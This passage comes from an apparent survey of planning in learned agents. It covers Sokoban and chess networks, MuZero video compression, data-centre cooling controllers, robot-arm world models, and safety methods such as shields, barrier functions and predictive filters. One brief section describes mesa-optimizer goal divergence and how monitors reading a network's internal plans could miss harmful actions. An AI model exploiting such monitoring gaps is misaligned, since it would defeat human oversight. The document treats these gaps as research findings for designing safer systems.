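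This evaluation is cruder than comparing returns because the path channels don't record how long a route is, even though every step reduces the return. The network usually chooses the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target, each missing only its last two squares, and it chose the longer one.

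The signals also fade with distance. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, and on a 40×40 board it couldn't extend a plan beyond 10 to 15 squares, so it has something like a planning horizon, although no designer chose it. In the 2024 study, it had failed on simple zigzag levels of 16×16 or larger, no matter how long it waited. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the internal state by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25×25, as well as a 40×40 level that requires backtracking, but a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on the 40×40 level. The researchers used their explanation of the mechanism to decide which weights to change, so the improvement at 1.2 supports that explanation.

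Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. *Pacing outside the box*, a post about the earlier study, uses the same term. Safety researchers worry that such a system's goals could differ from those it was trained on. In this agent, the difference is harmless. Training penalized long routes, but the network favours whichever route it completes first.

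### Look-ahead in a chess network

Like AlphaZero, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the search. The network is a transformer with a separate set of numbers for each of the board's 64 squares. It chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

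The researchers started from 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solves but a weaker one doesn't. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's next one after the opponent's reply. A probe identified the best third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network. The 92% applies only to difficult puzzles that the network gets right, so it is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary positions.

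To test whether the network uses this information, Jenner and colleagues replaced the activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered board. Doing this in layer 10, at the square where the third move would land, had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the one where the first move lands and the one changed on the altered board, had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

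A connection in layer 12 carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the strength of this connection to zero, while leaving about 1.5 million similar values unchanged, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability of the correct move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines of play. Probes could still detect the seventh move (the player's own fourth), but with low accuracy. In 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so it seems to consider more than one. The results depended strongly on the type of puzzle, and the layer-12 connection mattered most in lines that led to checkmate. Cruz acknowledges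 that these methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Leela's network learned to imitate the results of tree search by an earlier version, so only the Sokoban agent provides evidence on whether training on reward alone produces planning. Leela's case does suggest that a network trained to imitate search can learn some of the look-ahead as well as the search results.

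### Winning moves that the network finds and then drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, determined which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network chose a different one. In 87% of these, the winning line involved a sacrifice. In 68%, the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one.

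Look-ahead seemed to work even on puzzles that Leela failed to solve. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and disturbing that move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. In 97% of cases, Leela's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference in the late layers for safe play, in the chess sense of protecting the king and avoiding threats. When they adjusted the activity in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment must do more than restore answers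 that the network had dropped.

The training objective doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, 93% of its visits went to the winning move, so the network would have learned to imitate that move. More likely, the network carried over a habit that works in ordinary games to positions where it doesn't. Someone who had correctly identified the look-ahead mechanism would still have predicted the wrong move in all of these puzzles.

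### Objections to calling this planning

Probes can pick up information that a network contains but never uses. The circuit-level study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that the earlier Sokoban probes relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Directly changing the path channels redirected the agent's movement in 53% of cases, compared with 21% using the probe. For boxes, the figures were 86% and 82.5% respectively, so the main finding about box routes doesn't depend on the probes.

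The researchers also disagree about whether the Sokoban agent searches. Bush and colleagues think its planning strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent evaluates several complete plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this negative result. The circuits they described a year later fall somewhere in between. Routes compete on signal strength, whereas MuZero compares predicted returns. This competition seems to meet Bush and colleagues' second condition, which requires only that the agent evaluate plans by their predicted consequences.

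A more serious limit is that Sokoban and chess are both played on a grid, and both networks keep separate numbers for each square. A plan therefore has an obvious place to form, and researchers know where to look. Plans in a robot's control network might be much harder to find, or might not exist. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but these games also use grids. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The circuit-level account covers one architecture on one game, although the main structures reappeared in four more training runs.

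### Constraints that act only on an explicit planner

A model-free agent that plans inside its network has no explicit action sequences for a safety constraint to reject. Because a network can plan without a separate planner, removing the planner from an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop acting on distant consequences.

The problem can also arise with an explicit planner, because many planners use a policy network to propose actions. A constraint that checks every action before the agent executes it still applies to these proposals, but it covers only the consequences within the planner's horizon. For example, if the policy network proposes a push because of where the box will be 50 steps later, a three-step check could approve that push and each one after it, until harm is three steps away and possibly unavoidable.

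One alternative is to constrain the internal plan. Bush and colleagues did something similar by adding "never" to the squares on a short route in the agent's plan. At the most responsive layer, the agent took the long way in 98.8% of the walking levels but only 80.6% of the box-pushing ones. The method did not guarantee compliance, even in simple levels where the researchers already knew what the plan was about.

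Reading the plan without changing it could still give early warning, since a probe predicted most box moves 50 steps ahead. But a monitor reading the winning line from Leela's intermediate layers would often have predicted a sacrifice that the network never played. A monitor could also miss a harmful action if late layers replaced a harmless plan with a harmful one, so designers would still need to check the actions themselves.

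## Planning systems used in industry and on robots

By February 2022, MuZero was choosing compression settings for part of YouTube's live traffic, according to DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022). Planners in commercial use must stay within limits that games don't have, such as a file size or a temperature. The company that runs the planner usually also measures its performance.

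### Compressing video within a bitrate target

In VP9, a video format that YouTube uses, every frame has a compression setting from 0 to 255. A lower setting gives a better picture but uses more bits, and the whole video has to stay within a target bitrate. If the encoder uses too many bits on a quiet opening, it has too few left for an action scene at the end.

*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes MuZero-RC, which treats each frame as a move in a game. The researchers trained it on 20,000 short clips, with 200 simulations per frame.

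The main difficulty was meeting the bitrate target. A common approach subtracts a penalty for overshooting from the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. But no single weight suits every video, because a target that is easy to meet for an interview may be very hard to meet for a football match. When Mandhane and colleagues tried this approach with MuZero, the agent needed 256% more bits than libvpx, the standard VP9 encoder, for the same quality.

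They replaced the penalty with self-competition, which compares each attempt with a running average of the agent's earlier attempts at the same video and target. The agent gets a return of +1 or −1 by these rules:

- If the new attempt or the average is over the target, the agent gets +1 for an overshoot no larger than the average one, and −1 otherwise.
- If both are within the target, it gets +1 for quality at least as high as the average, and −1 otherwise.

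Suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second and the average attempt uses 530. A new attempt at 520 earns +1 even if the picture is worse. Once the average falls to 505, an attempt at 515 earns −1 regardless of quality, and an attempt at 510 earns +1 only if its quality is high enough. The target therefore takes priority over quality, and no one has to choose a weight to balance the two.

Mandhane and colleagues tested the agents on 3,062 five-second clips, each at nine targets:

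| Controller | Over target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| MuZero with adjustable penalty | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% |
| MuZero-RC | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% |
| MuZero-RC, bit-saving version | 16.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% |

The bit-saving version also rewards the agent for using fewer bits. Self-competition reduced violations but didn't eliminate them, because it affects only the reward and never rules out a setting.

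The bit-saving version needed 6.28% fewer bits than libvpx for the same quality as measured by PSNR, a pixel-error metric that the agent was trained to improve. The saving was only 1.88% by VMAF, which aims to match what viewers perceive.

The agent didn't search in these tests because search would have taken too long for practical encoding. Instead, it used the setting to which its policy network gave the highest probability. The network had learned from search, but the study didn't compare it with one trained without search, so the results don't show how much of the saving came from planning.

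Some of MuZero-RC's apparent foresight comes from information it receives in advance. The encoder scans the whole video beforehand, and the network receives statistics for every frame. In one clip with a scene change near the end, MuZero-RC had saved some bits from the first 140 frames, while libvpx ran short. The agent didn't have to predict the scene change, only how its settings would use up the bits.

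DeepMind reported measuring an average bitrate reduction of 4% on live traffic. The announcement doesn't say whether the live version uses search, but the time limit that ruled out search in the tests probably applies there too. Researcher Anton Zhernov told Fortune (2022) that the project was "one tiny step into the real world". Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) says the company later extended MuZero to decide how to group frames, which saved more bits.

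### Searching before release

A company can also run the search once and release only the result. AlphaDev, a version of AlphaZero, found faster sorting routines, which Google DeepMind added to a widely used C++ library. The company reports gains of 70% on short sequences and about 1.7% on sequences of more than 250,000 items. Anyone can time the released routines, so outsiders can check these gains far more easily than a saving inside YouTube.

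Google DeepMind also tried AlphaZero on Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. In experimental trials, AlphaZero cut the share of underused hardware by "up to 19%".

### Cooling a server floor

Google has also used model predictive control, which searches while the system is running. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for the fans and water valves on one of the company's server floors. The controller has to keep air temperature and pressure near their targets while using as little power and water as possible.

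The controller's world model is linear, so each prediction is a weighted sum of recent readings and settings. The model learned its weights in three hours, while the fan and valve settings changed at random within a safe range. Every 30 seconds, the controller makes a new plan of about 1,200 settings, using the gradient of the score to improve them.

The controller enforces limits on the fans and valves through the way it calculates each setting:

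new setting = max(lowest, min(highest, old setting + Δ · tanh(z)))

The planner can choose any number z, but tanh(z) always lies between −1 and 1, so the setting can't change by more than Δ. If a valve is 40% open and Δ is 5 percentage points, the next setting will be between 35% and 45%. Every plan stays within these limits, even if the model is wrong.

Temperature is harder to limit because the controller can't set it directly. The score penalizes the squared difference between the predicted temperature and its target. The planner may therefore accept a slightly high temperature to save power, and a model error could make the actual temperature higher still. Operators have to build any safety margin into the target.

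Lazic and colleagues ran the new controller for one day and compared it with a week of the existing controllers, using only periods when conditions were close to their targets. The new controller cost 6% less in dollars. A version that directly controlled the temperature of the air reaching the servers cost 9.3% less. The existing controllers used fewer resources when servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cool.

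*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits this work with a 17.9% cost reduction. That figure matches the fall in the controller's own score, from 142.2 to 116.7, but the controller reduced the cost in dollars by only 6%.

### Rejecting actions that may break a limit

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes another Google system, which controls data-centre cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system predicts how possible actions will affect energy use and looks for the one that uses the least energy within the operators' limits. It discards actions it has low confidence in. A local control system checks the chosen action again, and operators can take over at any time. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

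Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give more detail about a similar algorithm, BCOOLER. DeepMind and Google tested it at a university and a commercial complex with Trane, which supplies building-management systems. BCOOLER samples 100,000 actions at each decision. For each action, an ensemble of networks predicts energy use over a fixed period and the highest or lowest value that each constrained reading will reach. For an upper limit, BCOOLER keeps the action only if

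predicted highest value + α × disagreement ≤ limit

where disagreement is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions and α sets the level of caution. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 7°C and α is 1. An action with a predicted peak of 6.8°C and a disagreement of 0.3°C fails, because the sum is 7.1°C. One with a peak of 6.9°C and a disagreement of 0.05°C passes. BCOOLER usually picks the remaining action with the lowest energy estimate, after a similar adjustment for disagreement.

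Luo and colleagues' controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later readings. It could guarantee that its actions stayed within their limits, but keeping the readings within theirs depended on its predictions. They report that the readings stayed within their limits about as often as under the existing controller.

BCOOLER predicts totals and extremes instead of a sequence of states, so its planning is closer to looking up long-run values than to comparing rollouts. The researchers left out the decision about what order to switch on the cooling machines, because its effects last for weeks.

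### How the companies measured their savings

The cooling results come from very different comparisons:

| System | Compared with | Length of test | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-floor controller | Existing controllers, at a different time | About a day per version | 6% and 9.3% of cost |
| Google's direct cooling control | Performance before AI control | Nine months | 12% of energy at launch, about 30% later |
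| BCOOLER | Existing controller, on alternate days | Three months per site | 9% and 13% of energy |

The BCOOLER evaluation has the strongest design. Luo and colleagues alternated the controllers daily, discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. But they didn't assign days at random, and the tests took place between the warm and cool seasons. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather, so its savings over a full year could differ. The 30% figure is harder to interpret because it comes from comparing two periods, and other changes at the data centres may have contributed.

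None of these tests isolates the effect of search. Luo and colleagues say that comparing different versions of BCOOLER would have taken too long. Lazic and colleagues replaced separate controllers with one that coordinated the whole floor, and that coordination could save money even with very simple planning.

The companies involved measured all of these savings themselves, and they had little reason to publish failures. In 2016, Google claimed that neural-network recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that critics faulted this claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a 2025 report that reinforcement learning on recorded data cut energy use in a production data centre by 14–21%, though this kind of learning need not involve planning.

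There is also some doubt about whether Google's direct control system uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. It does count BCOOLER, but as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues, however, say that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres.

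Both research teams found that records from an existing controller can be poor training data for a planner. Such a controller repeats similar actions, so a network can predict the next readings well without using the actions. Luo and colleagues detected this by changing an action and checking whether the prediction changed. In Lazic and colleagues' tests, a model trained on a week of ordinary records led to about 7% higher control costs than one trained on three hours of random changes. Despite such problems, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy saved.

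### Robot arms that plan towards a picture

Experiments on robot arms provide clearer evidence that search itself is useful. V-JEPA 2-AC and its larger successor, RoboJEPA, start from random candidate actions instead of a trained policy's proposals, so their skill comes from the world model and the search together.

For each action, V-JEPA 2-AC runs ten rounds of the cross-entropy method with 800 samples each, which takes 16 seconds on one graphics processor. The researchers capped each movement of the arm at about 13 centimetres because the training data contained few larger ones. Because the planner plans only one step ahead, they gave it two intermediate goal pictures for pick-and-place tasks, one of the robot grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. Each attempt allows up to 18 actions, which take almost five minutes to plan.

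*V-JEPA 2* reports success in 80% of 20 pick-and-place attempts with a cup and 65% of 20 with a box. Octo, a policy that also received goal images, had success rates of 15% and 10%. The two systems also differ in their networks and training data, so search may not explain the whole gap. The researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate pictures, so the planner has to work out the whole task from a single image of the result. Their largest world model has 8 billion parameters and learned from robot recordings covering 12 types of robot. The table gives success rates on a real arm, alongside two policies that follow written instructions:

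| System | Grasp | Lift object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |

Zholus and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the policies were trained differently and received text instead of images. They suspect the policies did badly at lifting because their training data rarely contains the word "lift". RoboJEPA's low score on pick-and-place suggests that planning a long task without intermediate goals is still difficult.

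The RoboJEPA models are easier to compare because they were all tested with the same search settings. Success generally rose with model size. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed.

But in a simulated task where the arm had to reach around an obstacle, smaller models often beat larger ones. Larger models did better only after the researchers trained them on ten-step rollouts instead of two-step ones. Planning with the largest model still takes several seconds, even on multiple graphics processors.

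A robot that learns in imagination avoids this delay. Zholus and colleagues cite DayDreamer, a 2023 project in which physical robots used Dreamer to learn locomotion and manipulation. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy trained this way can keep its world model's biases even after it stops using the model.

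## Ways to put safety constraints into the search, and what they guarantee

BCOOLER, DeepMind's cooling controller, discards actions it predicts will break a temperature limit. Designers can instead build such a limit into the score of each plan, into the conditions a plan must meet, or into a separate check on every action. The choice affects what they can prove about the agent's behaviour. Every proof also depends on assumptions about the model, the definition of harm and, in some methods, a backup controller.

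### A budget for average harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost, C(s, a), and a budget, b, to the usual states, actions and rewards. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected safety cost stays within the budget:

maximize E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for an agent built on Dreamer. A task with several kinds of harm can have a separate cost and budget for each.

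The budget limits only the average cost per episode. Suppose one policy has no cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest, while another has a cost of 1 in every episode. Leaving discounting aside, both average 1, so both meet a budget of 1. If a cost of 1 is a scratched wall and a cost of 100 is an injured person, the constraint allows a policy that injures someone in 1% of episodes just as it allows one that scratches a wall in every episode.

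Discounting gives little weight to late harm. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 100 at step 500 adds only 0.66 to the discounted total, so a policy could cause that harm in every episode and still meet the budget. Designers can avoid this by adding up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses a stricter requirement that the agent respect every limit at every step with at least a chosen probability. If any harm counts as a violation, the policy with rare injuries passes at 99% but fails at 99.9%, and the policy that scratches a wall every time fails at any level above zero. The requirement limits how often harm occurs, but not how severe it is.

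### A penalty with an adjustable weight

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty, with a weight λ that changes during training:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of [return − λ(safety cost − b)]

In its simplest form, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It improves its policy for the current λ.
2. It measures the safety cost of its behaviour.
3. It sets λ to max(0, λ + η(safety cost − b)), where η is a small step size. The weight rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under.

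Suppose a robot can take a fast route, with a return of 10 and a safety cost of 3, or a slow one, with a return of 7 and no safety cost. The budget is 1. The fast route scores higher when λ is below 1, and the slow one when λ is above 1. Each fast trip raises λ by 2η and each slow trip lowers it by η, so the robot ends up taking the fast route about a third of the time. Its average safety cost is then 1 and its average return is 8, but every fast trip still has a safety cost of 3.

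The proven guarantees for this method are weak. In *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wen and Topcu (2018) point out that an earlier Lagrangian algorithm provably converges to a local saddle point, but that the policy it produces may still break the constraint. The policy and the weight are optimized in opposite directions, and at a local saddle point no small change to either one alone improves the objective in its direction.

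In the SafeDreamer version that combines this method with search, the weight λ depends on the safety cost of episodes in the actual environment, so the penalty grows only after the agent has incurred safety costs there. Huang and colleagues add that Lagrangian methods do poorly when the budget is close to zero, which they attribute to errors in the estimates of long-run cost. Most people would want a budget that low for serious harm.

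### Discarding unsafe plans

Wen and Topcu proposed a method that puts the constraint ahead of the reward. Their constrained cross-entropy method changes how the ordinary version picks its elites:

1. Draw a batch of candidates and estimate the return and safety cost of each.
2. If enough candidates are within the budget, discard the others and keep those with the highest returns.
3. If too few are within the budget, ignore return and keep the candidates with the lowest safety costs.
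4. Move the sampling curves towards the elites and repeat.

In the earlier puck example, suppose the table ends at 3.2 metres, just beyond the target at 3. The ordinary method's first elites were the pushes of 1.2, 2.0 and 3.4, with a mean of 2.2. The constrained method discards 3.4, because the puck would fall off, and keeps 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0. Their mean is only 1.2, so the constrained method needs more iterations to approach the target.

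Wen and Topcu searched over policies and evaluated them by running them. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same ranking to action sequences in a learned model, as does SafeDreamer, by Huang and colleagues. SafeDreamer scales each plan's predicted cost up to the length of an episode before comparing it with the budget. If an episode has 1,000 steps and the budget is 5, a 10-step plan with a predicted cost of 1 counts as about 100 and fails. This test doesn't depend on a learned value function for safety cost, but it ignores harm beyond the planning horizon. A variant adds a Lagrangian penalty that includes an estimate of later costs.

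Discarding unsafe candidates can work better than penalizing them when the agent is close to danger. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) considers a batch in which the safe candidates would fill less than half of the elite places. For example, if there are 20 places and only 8 safe candidates, a method that uses penalties fills the other 12 places with unsafe candidates, which shift the next batch towards danger. The robust method uses only the 8 safe ones.

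Wen and Topcu proved that, under technical conditions, their algorithm converges to an equilibrium, which may be only a local optimum. The proof requires the number of samples to grow and the size of the updates to shrink as the search goes on. It doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium meets the constraint. The theorem also doesn't cover a planner that runs a few rounds with a fixed number of samples. Such a planner can rate a harmful plan as safe if its cost predictions are wrong.

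### Why discarding fails at long horizons

A plan is safe only if all of its steps are. Suppose that 80% of random actions are safe at each step, independently of the others. The share of safe sequences then shrinks by a fifth with every extra step:

| Horizon | Safe sequences | Expected number among 512 | Chance that none is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 55 | practically zero |
| 20 | 1.15% | 5.9 | 0.3% |
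| 30 | 0.12% | 0.63 | 53% |
| 40 | 0.013% | 0.07 | 93% |

At 30 steps, a planner that draws 512 sequences finds no safe one about half the time. Drawing 65,536 would give it about 81 safe sequences on average, but at 50 steps the same number of draws would give it fewer than one on average.

Real planners do better than this because they use the results of each batch to choose the next. A random 30-step sequence has six unsafe steps on average, so keeping the sequences with the lowest cost moves the next batch towards safer actions. This works only if the safety cost measures how much harm a sequence does. If the cost is 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, almost every sequence in the first batch has the same cost, so the cost can't guide the search.

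In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) makes the more general criticism that no finite number of samples guarantees finding a safe plan, even if one exists. When every sample is unsafe, the planner can't determine whether it drew too few or whether no safe plan exists. The agent should keep searching in the first case and switch to an emergency procedure in the second.

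### A condition at every predicted step

Younger's planner uses the constraint to direct the search. It relies on a barrier function, h(z), which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. In this planner, h is the predicted distance to the nearest violation minus a safety margin. Every step of the plan has to satisfy

h(zₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α)h(zₖ)

With α = 0.05, the agent can cover at most 5% of its remaining distance to the boundary at each step. A robot 1.8 metres from the boundary may move 9 centimetres closer, while one 20 centimetres away may move only 1 centimetre closer. If the only requirement were that h stay positive, the robot could rush up to the boundary on the last step of its plan, and the next plan would have to start from there.

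The proof is short. If the condition holds at every step, then after k steps

h(zₖ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵏh(z₀)

which can't be negative if h(z₀) wasn't. The agent therefore never crosses the boundary. This requires an accurate model, a function h that correctly describes the danger, and an action that satisfies the condition in every state the agent reaches. Distance alone may not be enough, because a heavy robot that is 20 centimetres from a wall and moving fast may have no action that slows it in time.

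To find a plan that meets the condition, Younger uses successive convexification:

1. Start from a plan found by sampling.
2. Replace the model and the barrier with straight-line approximations that are accurate near this plan.
3. Solve the simplified problem, staying close enough to the plan for the approximations to hold.
4. Roll the new plan out in the full model, keep it if it is better, and repeat up to 40 times.

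The networks have to be smooth for this to work. Younger builds them so that the approximation error has a known upper bound, which grows with the square of the size of the change. If the search converges to a plan that meets the barrier condition, that plan is safe in the model and no small change would improve it. If it converges to a plan that doesn't meet the condition, there is probably no safe plan close to it.

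Younger acknowledges that this enforces safety in the learned model, not in the environment. Over a fifth of episodes in the main experiment still ended in a violation.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A shield leaves the agent's planner or policy unchanged and checks each action just before the agent executes it. If the action could lead to an unavoidable violation, the shield replaces it with another.

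In the original form, designers write the safety rule in formal logic, and a program computes the safe states from a finite model of the environment. The program starts with the set of all states that don't break the rule. It then removes any state where every available action might lead outside this set, and repeats this until nothing changes. From any remaining state, the agent can always avoid a violation.

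Suppose a cleaning robot uses one unit of charge per step and must not run flat away from its charger. The program first removes the states in which the robot is flat and away from the charger. It then removes those with one unit left and two or more steps to go, then those with two units left and three or more steps to go, and so on. The robot is safe exactly when its remaining charge is at least its distance from the charger in steps. A robot with five units left, four steps from the charger, may not move further away, because it would then have four units left and five steps to go.

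This guarantee holds for every policy the agent might use, even an untrained one, as long as the finite model includes everything that can happen. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) write in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this restricts the original approach to environments with discrete states and actions.

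For robots with cameras, researchers have trained networks to estimate the safe states. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, describe filters that use a safety value:

V(z) = min{l(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

Here l(z) measures how far state z is from failure, with negative values for failure, and z′ is the state that follows action a. V is therefore the closest the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If a car is 10 metres from a wall and needs 12 metres to stop, l is 10 but V is −2. The filter executes the proposed action if the predicted next state has a value above a chosen threshold, and otherwise executes the safest known action.

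This gives the same kind of guarantee as the battery example if the model is known and the values are exact. In these filters, however, a classifier trained on labelled failures supplies l, a world model predicts z′, and a network estimates V from imagined rollouts. If the world model predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, V will be too high and the filter will step in too late.

### Ending every plan where a safe controller can take over

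A short plan can be safe at every step and still end in a state where harm is unavoidable. A predictive safety filter prevents this by requiring each plan to end in a set of states, S, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Wabersich and Zeilinger compute the filter's action by solving this problem at every step:

minimize ‖a₀ − proposed action‖

subject to sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ), every state and action within its limits, and the last state in S

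The filter executes a₀, which is the proposed action if that action can start a safe plan, and otherwise the closest action that can.

When the filter finds no new plan that meets the conditions, it uses the rest of the previous plan, which still ends in S. If it finds no new plan before the old one runs out, the system will have reached S, where the known controller takes over. So if the model is exact and the system has a safe plan at the start, it stays safe indefinitely, whatever actions the learning agent proposes.

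With an inexact model, the real state drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger compensate by tightening the limits for later steps. At step i of the plan, each limit shrinks by a fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2))

where ε sets the size of the margin and ρ describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. In their simulated example, a pendulum has to swing upright without passing 185°. With their settings of ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the formula lowers this limit to 181° one step ahead, 149° ten steps ahead and 114° twenty steps ahead. The pendulum can still reach the top, because the filter replans at every step and the margin for the next step is small.

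They prove that for any such margin, the filter can tolerate model error up to some bound. If the error stays below this bound and a plan exists at the start, the system respects its limits at all times with the chosen probability. The theorem requires a valid set S and controller, and deviations that feedback can correct. It doesn't give the size of this bound, so the researchers chose their settings by simulation.

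The error bound also has to hold at every step. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, independently of the others, it fails at least once in about 9.5% of 1,000-step runs. Wabersich and Zeilinger later note in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that small departures from the assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem that allows limited violations, always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

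### Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding

Model predictive shielding checks the same kind of condition by simulation. It needs a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. A state is recoverable if, in simulation, the backup policy brings the agent from that state to a safe standstill within N steps without violating a safety constraint. The agent may execute an action only if the next state is recoverable.

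Suppose a robot has 9 free squares ahead and is moving at 3 squares per step. At each step it can change its speed by 1, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. Braking to a stop from speed v takes (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 more squares.

| Action | New speed | Squares left | Squares needed to stop | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4 | 5 | 6 | No |
| Keep speed | 3 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
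| Brake | 2 | 7 | 1 | Yes |

Accelerating wouldn't cause a collision on this step or the next two, so a check that looked only two or three steps ahead would allow it. But simulating the backup policy shows that by then a collision would be unavoidable.

If the policy proposes accelerating, the standard method brakes. This is safe but often unhelpful, because the robot could have kept its speed or, with room to steer, gone around the obstacle. Banerjee and colleagues developed Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding (DMPS) to find a better replacement. At every decision, DMPS does the following:

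1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there.
3. If that state is recoverable, the agent executes the action.
4. If not, a planner searches for the best sequence of n steps that passes only through recoverable states, and the agent executes the first action.
5. If the planner finds no such sequence, the backup policy chooses the action.

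The planner in step 4 uses the same objective as TD-MPC2, with the learned policy's value function, Q, estimating the return after n steps.

The safety proof works by induction. The agent starts in a recoverable state, and any action from step 3 or step 4 leads to another recoverable state. An action from the backup policy does too, because the rest of its stopping manoeuvre remains available. The agent therefore always has a safe way to stop, both during and after training. The proof doesn't depend on how good the learned policy, the planner or Q is, because their quality affects only the return.

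Banerjee and colleagues also bound how much return a replacement action loses compared with the best possible action. If Q is wrong by at most B in the states that the agent can reach in n steps, and the search falls short of the best plan by at most εₚ, the loss is at most

2Bγⁿ + εₚ

As in the earlier bound for lookahead with an imperfect value function, the factor γⁿ shrinks slowly when the discount factor is high. The proof also requires the best course of action to pass through recoverable states. If the best safe route requires moving too fast for the backup policy to stop, the planner excludes it, even with a longer horizon.

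The researchers tested DMPS on 13 simulated tasks with a horizon of five steps. Eight of these had moving obstacles, such as rotating circular walls that surround the goal and have one small opening each. The table gives results for an agent that can accelerate in any direction, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Overrides per episode, standard | Overrides per episode, DMPS | Return, standard | Return, DMPS |
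|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One gate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two gates | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two gates, thick walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |

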